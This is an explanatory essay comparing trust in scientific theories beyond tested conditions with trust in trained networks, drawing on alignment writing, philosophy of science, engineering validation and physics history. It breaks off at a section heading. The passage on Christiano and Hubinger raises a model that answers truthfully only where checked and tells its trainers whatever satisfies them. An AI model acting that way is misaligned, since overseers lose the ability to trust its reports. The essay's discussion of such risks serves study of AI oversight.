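# Trusting scientific theories beyond their tested domain, and whether trained models can earn the same trust

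## Why compare trusting a model with trusting a scientific theory?

A scientific theory is a general account of how some part of the world behaves, and scientists often rely on one in conditions where nobody has tested it. Engineers, for example, calculate a rocket's path before anyone has flown it. The gravity that pulls a stone to the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit. Nguyen (2026) uses this example in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* to show how far a theory in the natural sciences can apply beyond its original setting.

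Neural networks raise a similar question. A network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs match a supply of examples. Developers then test the trained network, or model, on further questions whose answers they know. If it does well, people start using it, and eventually they ask it questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a machine part has damage that no instrument can reach, what will happen many years from now, or whether a very long argument is correct or merely convincing. They then have to decide whether the model's good record on the first set of questions is a reason to trust its answers to the second. Scientists have faced the same decision about theories for centuries, and they have arguments for when such trust is reasonable. Comparing models with theories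 is a way to find out whether any of those arguments also apply to models.

### Learning from a weak supervisor

Training a program to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable requires a large number of reviews labelled with the right answer. The source of the labels is called the supervisor. People who read every review make a good supervisor but an expensive one. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers a much cheaper substitute for sorting documents of this kind, in which rules label a text positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". These rules act as a weak supervisor, which is normally a person or a smaller model whose imperfect labels train a stronger model. They mislabel some reviews ("an incredible waste of an evening") and leave most of the others unlabelled because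 they contain neither word.

Let y(x) be the true label of a review x, and ỹ(x) the label that the rules give it. The rules label the reviews in a set S but not those in a set T. Training searches for a model that disagrees with ỹ as rarely as possible on S, but the user wants one that disagrees with y as rarely as possible on S and T together. Training uses neither the true labels nor the reviews in T.

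A powerful model might simply copy the rules, and Lang and colleagues describe one that does. It classifies a text by adding up a weight for each word. Training can give it a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, so that it matches the rules perfectly on S and is useless on T. Their other model is a simple classifier trained on the same labels, but it takes its input from SentenceBERT, a network that has already processed a lot of text and turns sentences of similar meaning into similar lists of numbers. This model does better than the rules on the reviews they cover and reasonably well on the reviews they leave out.

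One of these gains is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model does better than the weak supervisor that trained it. Experiments with language models have found this effect to be widespread. The other is coverage expansion, in which a trained model answers correctly on inputs its supervisor could not label at all. Lang and colleagues prove a theorem about when coverage expansion will occur. The difference between the two classifiers comes from their inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others that fit equally well. A classifier that starts from SentenceBERT's numbers cannot easily treat "incredible" and "wonderful" differently, but one that counts words can.

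Suppose somebody reads five hundred reviews and compares the model's answers with the truth. The tested domain is the range of reviews checked this way, and using the model anywhere else is extrapolation. The tested domain can be wider than S, because a person can read a review that the rules don't cover. Researchers can measure coverage expansion only where they have labels that the supervisor lacked.

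Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it later receives. If the review classifier moves to a website for fans of horror films, where "horrible" is often praise, its record on ordinary reviews is a poor guide to its accuracy there. Other changes of input are harder to spot. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports a common belief that networks are good at interpolation (answering between the data points they have seen) and bad at extrapolation. It contrasts this with an argument by Balestriero and colleagues that almost all practical predictions on high-dimensional data are extrapolative. An image or a text has so many independent features that a new one nearly always falls outside the region enclosed by the training examples, yet networks handle most new photographs well. Geometric distance from the training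 data is therefore of little help in deciding whether to trust a network, and it is more useful to ask on which kinds of input somebody has compared its answers with the truth.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote a post on what he called inaccessible information. His example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. People can train and check it against what she says. To predict well, the model may need a detailed internal representation of her thoughts, but nobody can check an answer to the question "What is Alice thinking?"

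Christiano describes two ways information can become accessible. The first is direct checking, where a person can verify the claim, if necessary with the help of other accessible information. Checking is a matter of degree, so for simplicity he counts anything that people could test even once during training. The second is transfer, where the simplest model that provides some checkable information may also provide other information. For example, a model that predicts the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. If the simplest way to predict a day were a fully accurate physical simulation, people could run the simulation for longer. Christiano thought this kind of transfer "kind of dicey" and said he did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

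He then defines accessible information as the smallest set closed under both routes. The set starts with what people can check and adds whatever transfers from that. People use the additions to check more, and the process repeats until it adds nothing new. All other information is inaccessible. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explanation of the idea, gives an example of one step, in which people who trust a short-term weather forecaster might extrapolate it to test a long-term hurricane forecaster.

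Christiano regarded scientific theories as prototypical cases of inferring unobservable things from observable ones. Physicists infer the electron, for example, from the behaviour of objects large enough to see. The best defence of a theory may be that its predictions have been right so far, and a person who has not learned the theory cannot understand its claims about, say, the mass of the Higgs boson. Trained networks are similar in both respects. Christiano nevertheless worried much less about theories, because they are usually extremely simple. He worried more about cases that resemble intuition. A person may feel that Alice dislikes them, that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, and be unable to justify the feeling except by pointing to a large bundle of hunches with a good record. Machine learning does something close to choosing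 whichever bundle best fits the data.

### Two rules that agree on every checked point

A few numbers make clear why simplicity carries so much weight here. Suppose people can measure a quantity at six points, x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and get 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The obvious rule is doubling: the quantity equals 2x. A rival rule is

2x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)/720.

At each of the six points, one factor in the long product is zero, so the whole product is zero and the rival rule gives the same answer as doubling.

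| x | Doubling rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 (checked) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 8 | 16 | 44 |
| 10 | 20 | 230 |

Between the checked points the two rules never differ by more than about 0.03, so extra measurements there would separate them only if they were very precise. At x = 10, however, one answer is more than eleven times the other. Replacing 1/720 with another constant can produce any value at x = 10, not just 230, without changing the six checked answers. A measurement at x = 6 would eliminate this rival, but a new one with the extra factor (x − 6) could fit all seven points, and the same is true for any finite number of checks. Underdetermination is this situation, in which the evidence fits several rival accounts that disagree elsewhere.

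Almost everybody would choose doubling, because they prefer a rule with one constant to a rule with a long term that isn't needed to fit the six measurements. That preference doesn't come from the measurements. It is an inductive bias, which people have too, and it can mislead them. If x is the weight hanging from a spring and the quantity is the spring's stretch, doubling holds until the metal begins to deform permanently and then fails. Someone who understands how metal deforms can estimate where that happens, but the six readings alone are not enough.

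### What would make transfer trustworthy?

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's post that he did not see why the simplest model's output should count as accessible. That model's answers could be right wherever people check and false elsewhere, for instance if it gives whatever answer would most satisfy the people training it. Christiano replied that he had meant something narrower. The weight of Neptune becomes accessible if the model transfers to reporting it correctly, but not if the model transfers to saying that Neptune weighs 100 kg.

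He also tried a more formal version, which he described as less correct. He gave every question a code and considered the simplest function that returns the right answer for the code of every accessible question. If the same function returns the true answer to a new question when given some further code, the new question is accessible too.

Hubinger accepted the definition but thought it did not help much. He argued that without an independent reason to believe the transfer is correct, such as a strong guarantee of robustness, people have to treat everything they get by transfer as suspect, since they cannot tell which parts are true. Both positions can be right, because Christiano's definition concerns what the simplest function does, while Hubinger was asking what anyone has grounds to believe about it, and a person needs those grounds to decide whether to act on an answer.

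Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that in engineering, the grounds for trusting a system beyond its tested cases come from a theory of how it works. Imagine a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking them up in an enormous table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests. On Worden's view, this shows only that it works for those 120 cases, because the only available theory of the program is the table itself. People trust a pocket calculator because they have a short theory of how it works, from which they can prove that it handles every pair of numbers, and the tests confirm the theory. Worden then argues that no tractable theory of a large neural network is possible, since it would have to be a catalogue of billions of weights.

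Worden's argument goes too far in two places. If the 120 test cases are a random sample of the cases that users will bring, 120 successes do support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the program fails on fewer than about 2.5 per cent of the others. That inference needs no theory of the device, but it does require the tests and the later uses to come from the same source. This condition fails where extrapolation begins, because nobody can draw a sample of answered questions from a domain in which nobody has the answers. So Worden is right about extrapolation but wrong about the tested domain. His argument from the number of weights is weaker still. He himself observes that a steam locomotive is a complicated machine with one simple and important property, that it almost never leaves its rails. A list of weights is the most detailed description of a network, but it need not be the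 only one, and whether networks have simple properties like the locomotive's is a question for research.

### Three supports and three ways to apply them

Scientists have three main reasons to trust a theory outside its tested domain. The first is a known mechanism, the parts and steps that produce a result rather than a correlation that describes it, which lets scientists work out what will change when conditions change. The second is unification, in which one law with few adjustable constants accounts for many separate facts, so the theory is unlikely to fit them all by accident. The third is novel prediction, in which the theory correctly predicts something that nobody used in building it. This is evidence that the theory captures more than the facts it was built from. Each of the three rules out rival theories that the original data could not.

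How these apply to a network depends on what takes the place of the theory. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a thought experiment about a world that has machine learning but never had Newton. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days, train a network on the records, and find that it accurately predicts positions many days ahead.

They might treat the model as a theory and trust its forecasts for the distant future as other people trust Newton's. Their trust would then rest entirely on the network's own record and construction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) connects this to an old dispute over whether science needs unobservable entities, such as fields and quarks, or only reliable relations among observations. A network can look like a pure instrument for prediction, and the paper holds that prediction is necessary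 but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. It adds that the line between the two is less clear than it seems, because networks trained only on protein sequences learn representations of the proteins' structure and function.

Alternatively, they might try to get a theory from the model, an account that people read out of the network, judge and apply themselves. If they managed to extract the law of gravity, they could throw the network away. In the thought experiment, the network is presumed to have in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, because this is surely the most compact way to predict the planets. A commenter called this unrealistic, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without any such laws. Later evidence favours the commenter. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models,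 that predicted orbits almost perfectly but had only a low inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes up the same problem and notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear. Good predictions alone therefore don't guarantee that the network contains a law to extract.

The remaining possibility is a theory of how networks learn that predicts what a given network will do on new inputs. The theory would be about the network rather than the planets, and people would trust the network's forecasts as far as the theory justified doing so. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and that it has much in common with classical and statistical mechanics. Nguyen is more reserved. He grants that a few results already apply well beyond the cases that produced them, above all the scaling laws, which relate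 a network's error at the end of training to its size, its data and the computation used to train it, and which hold across many orders of magnitude. But he points out that nobody has a universally robust way to decide when an input lies outside the distribution of the training data. For the review classifier, a scaling law might forecast how far the average error would fall with ten times as many reviews, but nobody could learn from it that the horror fans mean "horrible" as a compliment.

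## How does science justify using a theory where it has not been tested?

People usually defend relying on a theory in untested conditions by pointing to its past success. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much that success proves. Engineers must decide whether to trust a particular calculation, so they have had to look for reasons beyond the theory's record.

### Does success show that a theory is true?

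Scientific realism is the view that science "seeks the truth and sometimes finds it", as Alan Musgrave put it in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*. Its main defence is the no-miracles argument. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, quoted in an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, called realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". For example, engineers have designed many devices on the assumption that electrons exist. If electrons did not exist, it would be a strange coincidence that so many of these devices work. The argument matters for extrapolation because anything that follows logically from a true theory is also true, including its predictions for untested conditions.

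The argument is more convincing for a single theory than for science as a whole. *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) describes how Jean Perrin showed, early in the twentieth century, that roughly a dozen experimental methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, which fixes the size of atoms. If atoms did not exist, this agreement would be an astonishing coincidence, because a dozen separate measurements could easily have disagreed. Making the same judgment about science as a whole would require knowing how often false theories succeed.

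In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that today's successful theories will probably be abandoned as false, because many past theories that made successful predictions were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* covers this argument, now known as the pessimistic induction. Sadi Carnot's 1824 memoir on heat engines is a good example. Carnot took heat to be a fluid that drove an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water drives a mill, without being used up. No such fluid exists, and engines do turn some heat into work. Yet he was right that the two temperatures limit what any engine can do, and engineers still rely on that limit when they design power stations.

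The history of successful but false theories can also count against realism without a prediction that present theories will prove false. In *Scientific Realism*, Lyons argues that Laudan's 1981 paper is about whether anyone can justifiably believe the realist's claim that successful theories are approximately true. On this reading, each successful but false theory counts directly against that claim. Lyons notes that Laudan did endorse the prediction in other texts.

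In a 2006 book, another philosopher, Kyle Stanford, raised the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but they can eliminate only the rivals that somebody has thought of. In the past, the evidence often fitted the accepted theory and its eventual replacement equally well, but nobody had yet thought of the replacement. The rival to the doubling rule in the previous section was easy to write down, but an astronomer in 1800 could not have tested Newton's theory of gravity against Einstein's, because Einstein's did not exist yet.

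*Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter that shares Norton's view of induction, replies to the pessimistic induction with the case of a 20-year-old American, who will live another 20,319 days on average. Each day she infers that this day is not her last, and she will be wrong exactly once, which is no reason to doubt the inference today. The chapter argues that the pessimistic induction makes the same mistake by discounting the evidence for every present science without looking at any of it. This is a fair complaint about a science like ordinary chemistry, where the evidence is enormous. But an actuary knows the failure rate of the daily inference, whereas nobody has a complete count of successful theories and their fates. Extrapolation also takes a theory into unusual conditions, and surviving 5,000 ordinary days is poor evidence that the same person will survive her first jump out of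 an aeroplane.

A theory doesn't have to be true to be useful in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, and engineers use it every day. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that a false theory can still give valid predictions if its faults don't significantly affect the quantity being predicted. The user has to know where those faults are and how large they are. *Small-r realism* observes that calling a theory "approximately true" doesn't help with this, because the phrase gives no information about where the theory fails.

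### Facts that license an inference

Norton thinks that facts about the subject matter justify an induction, and that philosophers have been wrong to look for the justification in its form. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemistry textbooks routinely give the melting point of an element from measurements on a few samples, and nobody should do that for wax. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

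Norton concludes that there is no universal rule of induction. Facts about the subject matter license each inference, and only within their own domain, which he sums up as "All induction is local". People who want a universal rule usually try to repair the simple one, for instance by restricting it to things that are "uniform". Norton replies that they must then define "uniform". If the definition leaves out particular facts about materials such as bismuth and wax, the word means only "whatever the rule works for". If it includes such facts, the rule is no longer universal. He thinks the same of Bayesian methods, which revise degrees of belief by a fixed formula, because that formula is also a template that has to be filled in with facts.

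On this account, people make an extrapolation safer by learning more about the subject, and more examples may not help. A chemist who melts a thousand pieces of the same candle learns nothing about other waxes. The fact that justifies an extrapolation can also show where to be careful. When Norton writes that elements are "generally" uniform, he includes the word "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, have several solid forms with different melting points.

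Critics have mostly attacked Norton's claim that his theory escapes the old problem of how to justify induction at all. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* mentions a different objection from Thomas Kelly, based on cases where people seem to reason well without knowing any relevant local facts. It defends Norton against one such case, put forward by Richard Dawid. For extrapolation, Norton's view that the licensing facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist knows them causes more trouble. Hubinger's objection to Christiano applies here too, since a person who has to act needs to know the fact. They will have learned it through earlier inductions, such as those from measurements on many elements, which is tolerable as long as people have tested those inductions more thoroughly than the conclusion they support.

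### Theories with a known error

Physicists have a particularly clear way to say where a theory fails. Newton's formula for the energy of a body with mass m and speed v is ½mv². Einstein's special relativity gives a different formula, which expands into a series:

K = ½mv² × [1 + (3/4)(v/c)² + (5/8)(v/c)⁴ + …]

Here c is the speed of light. Newton's formula drops every term in the series after the 1, and the largest dropped term, (3/4)(v/c)², estimates the relative error. The table compares this estimate with the true gap, the amount by which Einstein's energy exceeds Newton's, as a percentage of Newton's.

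| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Estimated error | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000026 (a satellite in low orbit) | 0.00000005% | 0.00000005% |
| 0.1 | 0.75% | 0.76% |
| 0.3 | 6.75% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 23.8% |
| 0.9 | 60.75% | 220% |

The estimated correction to Newton's formula is very accurate at low speeds. It gets worse as the speed rises, because the remaining terms are no longer small, and at nine-tenths of the speed of light it is far out. Even there it is a useful warning, since a calculated correction of 61 per cent shows that Newton's formula no longer applies.

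Physicists in 1850 could not have known the number 3/4, which comes from relativity, but they could still have estimated the error at untested speeds. Suppose they had written the energy as ½mv² × [1 + a(v/V)² + …], where V is the unknown speed at which new physics becomes important and a is an unknown number that is neither very large nor very small. There is no term in v/V alone, because the energy should vary smoothly with velocity and be the same in either direction. If an experiment then confirms ½mv² to one part in a million at some speed, the correction there is below a millionth. The correction grows with the square of the speed, so at ten times the speed it should be below one part in ten thousand. At a thousand times the speed the bound reaches 100 per cent, and the experiment no longer supports Newton's formula.

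An effective theory is one that physicists expect to hold only up to a certain scale, usually an energy. They handle its errors roughly as Chen (2023) describes in *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?*. They choose a cut-off well above the energies they can reach and ignore everything beyond it. The theory works suitably far below the cut-off, but its predictions become very inaccurate near it, where the ignored details start to matter. Similarly, an engineer can calculate how heat moves through a wall from its temperature and conductivity without following any molecules. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, describes how particle physicists came to see even the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, as the low-energy limit of a deeper theory.

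A theory's own predictions sometimes show that it has a limit. Enrico Fermi's theory of the 1930s works very well for radioactive beta decay, but it gives probabilities greater than one for collisions at a few hundred times the energy contained in a proton's mass, so it must fail somewhere below that energy. This is only an upper limit, and the theory actually fails at a lower energy because it omits the W boson, a particle with about 86 times the proton's mass.

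All of this assumes that the unknown numbers, such as a, are neither enormous nor tiny. Many physicists have expected this. One version of the principle known as naturalness requires such numbers to be about one unless a symmetry keeps them small. Rosaler and Harlander (2018), in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, describe how naturalness led physicists to expect new phenomena at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which had not appeared by then. They add that this doesn't settle whether the principle is wrong, because a deeper theory might still explain the odd values. Even so, a respected principle about the size of unknown terms supported a forecast that had not come true, which is reason enough for caution when extrapolating. Smooth corrections also don't cover abrupt changes, such as the point at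 which a spring's metal starts to deform permanently.

Effective theories also suggest an answer to Laudan. Philosophers call it effective realism, the view that we should believe only what a theory implies about the world within its range. Chen likes the idea but points out that the effective theory of quantum gravity relies on a background spacetime defined at arbitrarily small distances, far below the scale at which the theory applies. Physicists can't simply drop that background because it is part of the theory's explanations. So they cannot always separate the parts of a theory that deserve belief from the parts that don't. *Small-r realism* reports the same problem with Carnot's memoir, where it is unclear even in hindsight which of his assumptions were indispensable.

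### Testing the weak part of a trusted theory

Most practical calculations combine a law that nobody doubts with a formula that is much less certain. Oliver and colleagues built a method around this fact. (A "model" in this literature is a formula or a simulation, not a trained network.)

The laws of motion apply to a new building under load, but they don't specify how strongly steel resists stretching. Engineers supply that with an embedded model, such as the rule that the force in the steel is proportional to the stretch, and they find its constants by pulling on bars in a laboratory. Nobody has tested the building, but if every piece of steel in it will experience a stretch and a temperature at which the bars have been tested, the engineers can extrapolate to the whole building without extrapolating the rule for steel. Oliver and colleagues require that the extrapolation rely on the trusted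 law, and that the less reliable embedded model be used only within the range where it has been calibrated and tested.

Oliver and colleagues also put the uncertainty inside the embedded model. An influential approach, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2001, instead compares a simulation's output with measurements and fits a statistical description of the gap. This works for the quantity that people measured, but the gap for how far a beam bends doesn't determine the gap for when it will collapse. In Oliver and colleagues' method, an unknown quantity τ becomes τₘ + ε, where τₘ is the imperfect formula and ε is a random term for its error. The trusted law carries the same ε through to every output, measured or not, so measurements of bending can help to determine the uncertainty about collapse.

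The work has three stages. In calibration, people fit the unknown constants to the measurements and estimate the uncertainty in each. In validation, they check whether every measurement is a plausible outcome of the simulation, given all the uncertainties. In predictive assessment, they ask whether those tests were relevant to the prediction they want. If the prediction depends heavily on a constant that barely affected any measurement, a good fit is no reason to trust it. They also check whether the new conditions would take any embedded model outside its range.

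A weight on a spring, with a damper that slows it down, is an example of the method. Newton's second law is the trusted part. The embedded models are a spring force of −k times the displacement and a damping force of −c times the velocity, where k and c are unknown constants. Oliver and colleagues simulated a "true" system in which the damper's fluid warms up with use, so that c changes over time, and then analyzed the data as if they didn't know this. Their data were the positions of a mass of 1 and a mass of 2 at nine moments, with a little noise added. The task was to predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5.

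They imagined three analysts with different knowledge. One believes the simple formulas are correct and needs only the values of k and c. The best fit gives k of about 2.95, close to the true 3, and the errors look small. But for several measurements, the chance of a result so far from the prediction is about one in a million or less. The analyst cannot explain the errors or say how large they will be for a heavier mass, so the method rejects the calculation.

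Another analyst knows the damping formula is faulty but not why. They can account for the measurements by treating c as varying at random. Oliver and colleagues still don't allow extrapolation to a mass of 5, because nobody can say whether the misfit will grow or shrink there without an idea of what causes it.

The last analyst has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass should lose energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm less and c should vary less. If so, the uncertainty found at a mass of 1 will be more than wide enough at a mass of 5. The analyst checks this against data for a mass of 2. Fitting those data separately reduces the spread in c from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected. The analyst then predicts the maximum speed at a mass of 5, and the true value falls well within the predicted range.

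The two analysts who doubt the damping formula have the same equations, data and statistical description of the error. Only one is justified in extrapolating, because only that analyst knows what causes the error. The example is small and the researchers wrote both the puzzle and the answer, but the principle agrees with Norton's, since a fact about dampers justifies the extrapolation. Somebody with a neural network that predicts well for unknown reasons is more like the analyst who can fit the errors but not explain them.

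Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the trusted knowledge is correct, and that the checks may not detect an error in it. The checks may also miss an unrecognised phenomenon that affects the prediction but not the measurements.

### What later work has added

Researchers have since applied the method to harder problems. *Representing model inadequacy* (2016) used it for a simplified simulation of chemical reactions, with nine combinations of mixture and starting temperature. The method accounted for most of the difference between this simulation and a more detailed one, but still needed some refinement. *A Stochastic Operator Approach to Model Inadequacy with Applications to Contaminant Transport* (2017) applied it to the movement of pollutants. *Non-Deterministic Extension of Plasma Wind Tunnel Data Calibrated Model Predictions* (2024) extended calculations calibrated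 in a wind tunnel to flight conditions.

In *Bayesian Calibration for Prediction in a Multi-Output Transposition Context*, Sire, Garnier and colleagues (2024) try to predict quantities that nobody has ever measured. Their test case is a simulation of the Taylor impact test, in which a metal cylinder is fired at a wall. They used about ten observations of one of the simulation's three outputs to predict all three, then repeated the exercise with each of the other outputs as the measured one. They represent the simulation's error by letting extra inputs vary, including purely numerical ones such as the fineness of the grid. They note that this approach cannot represent the real error if changing those inputs doesn't alter the output enough.

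The constants that best fit the data may also differ from the true ones. Suppose people time falling balls in a room and fit a formula that ignores air resistance. The best-fitting value for the strength of gravity will be slightly below the real 9.8 metres per second squared, because air slows the balls. This lower value predicts falls in the room better than the true value does, but it would be less accurate in a vacuum. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) say that existing calibration methods largely fail at extrapolation, and they aim to recover the true physical constants instead of the best-fitting ones.

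The data alone cannot identify those constants, because for any value of a constant, some error term would make the simulation fit perfectly. This is the underdetermination described in the previous section. Li and Xiong address it by assuming a value for the average error that would remain over certain ranges of conditions if the constants were right. They set this average to zero when they have no better estimate. In one industrial case, the mirrors in machines that print computer chips, they report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in their data and much better results than with existing methods. How well this works elsewhere depends on whether the assumption is roughly true there, which nobody can determine from the same measurements.

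*Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that a model's errors generally grow as conditions move away from the sampled ones, but that trust also depends on whether the system stays in the same physical regime, meaning that the same few patterns of motion still dominate. If nobody can identify the regime's boundary, the paper proposes testing the model on held-back points outside the sampled range and fitting a curve to the errors there to forecast the errors farther out. This is reasonable over short distances, but the forecast is itself an extrapolation and would miss a sudden change beyond the last test point.

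*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) extends a network's range in small steps. The network predicts the next point beyond its range, the researchers compare the prediction with an exact solution, and if it is accurate enough they add it to the network's history and repeat. This is a good way to measure how far a network can extrapolate on a problem whose answer is known. A real problem has no exact solution to check each step against, so an error in one step would become part of the data for the next.

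### Neptune, Vulcan and Castle Bravo

Astronomers have made the same inference twice, and it succeeded only once. By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly off the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

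Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was moving slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted, by what astronomers now put at 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 he again kept the laws and proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing the supposed planet, which was named Vulcan, but none of the sightings held up when checked. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

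In the engineers' terms, Newton's law was the trusted part and the list of bodies in the solar system was the embedded model. Blaming the list was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, as Norton would expect, but facts about the planets distinguish them. Relativity's extra motion per orbit is roughly three times (v/c)² of a full turn. Mercury moves at about 47 kilometres a second, which gives about 8 hundred-millionths of a turn, or a tenth of an arcsecond, per orbit, and it completes about 415 orbits a century. Uranus moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so the same formula gives about 0.002 arcseconds in an orbit of 84 years, far too little to notice. Nobody could do this calculation before Einstein, so nobody knew that Newton's law would fail first for Mercury. Years of looking for Vulcan and not finding it corrected the mistake. People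 who extrapolate to a question that nobody can check cannot correct a mistake this way.

The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb underestimated its yield because they overlooked a nuclear reaction. When the United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, the yield was about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, which have different numbers of neutrons. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. Under the very fast neutrons of the explosion, lithium-7 produced tritium too. Radioactive fallout reached the inhabitants of nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

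Norton's example of bismuth helps explain the error. Samples of an element have the same chemistry, so a chemist can safely treat lithium-6 and lithium-7 alike. Their nuclear reactions differ, so that reasoning doesn't apply to a bomb. The designers knew this and treated the two isotopes differently, but they were wrong about how lithium-7 would behave at high energies. Even the most careful work on the known reactions would not have corrected the prediction, because an uncertainty estimate for lithium-6 doesn't cover a lithium-7 reaction that nobody had included.

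### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every calculated risk or margin of error is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. People who study catastrophic risks have stressed how much this matters when the calculated risk is very small. Let X be a disaster, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion. Suppose also that one argument of this kind in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a hundred if this one does. The second half of the sum is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated risk, which therefore barely affects the total.

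A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the sum uses one in a hundred, rather than certainty, as the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Both of the added numbers are guesses, and someone could reasonably choose others, but the result holds under quite large changes to them. If the chance of disaster after a flaw is one in a hundred, the possibility of a flaw outweighs the calculated risk unless the chance of a flaw is below one in ten million, and very few arguments in any science deserve that much confidence.

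The effect is weaker for ordinary predictions. If engineers calculate a 5 per cent chance that a part will fail within a year, a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed can add at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The effect matters most when people use a theory to claim near-certainty in conditions where they have no record to compare it with.

The best remedy is a second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term of the sum in the example above falls to one in a hundred million. But arguments are seldom independent, because the people who make them have learned from the same textbooks. For example, two teams that treated lithium-7 as inert would both have predicted about 6 megatons.

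## Does knowing a network's mechanism tell us how it will behave on new inputs?

Knowing the mechanism behind a result is one of the best reasons to expect it to hold in new conditions, as it was for the analyst who had noticed the warm damper. But the designers of Castle Bravo understood most of what would happen inside their bomb, and one reaction they overlooked still more than doubled the yield. Biologists and doctors depend on mechanisms because they often cannot experiment on the cases that matter most to them. Their successes and failures help show what to expect from mechanistic interpretability, the research into the computations inside trained networks.

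### Mechanisms in biology and medicine

Toxicologists test chemicals on animals because they cannot poison people, but species sometimes respond differently. Aflatoxin B1, which comes from a mould on peanuts and maize, causes liver cancer in rats at low doses, while mice tolerate far more. In rats, mice and humans, the liver turns the poison into a reactive molecule that damages DNA. Mice have an enzyme that neutralises this molecule much more effectively than the rat and human enzymes do, so rats are a better guide than mice to what the poison does to people. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this case in a 2008 book on extrapolation in biology and the social sciences.

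In the method Steel calls comparative process tracing, researchers work out the mechanism in one species, identify the steps where another species is likely to differ, and compare the two at those steps. He developed it partly to answer a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can extrapolate from rats to humans only if the mechanism works the same way in both, but if they knew how it works in humans, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel replied that partial knowledge of humans is enough. A difference at an early step often has to affect a later one, so measuring the later step can rule out many differences at once. For example, toxicologists can measure DNA damage in human liver cells without causing cancer in anyone.

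The reply holds only if researchers know where the important differences are likely to be, and sometimes they don't. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors prescribed them. When a trial compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but they could also trigger fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Researchers in evidence-based medicine have similarly objected to reasoning from mechanisms, because knowledge of a mechanism is usually incomplete and laboratory findings may not hold for ordinary patients.

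### The same weights on every input

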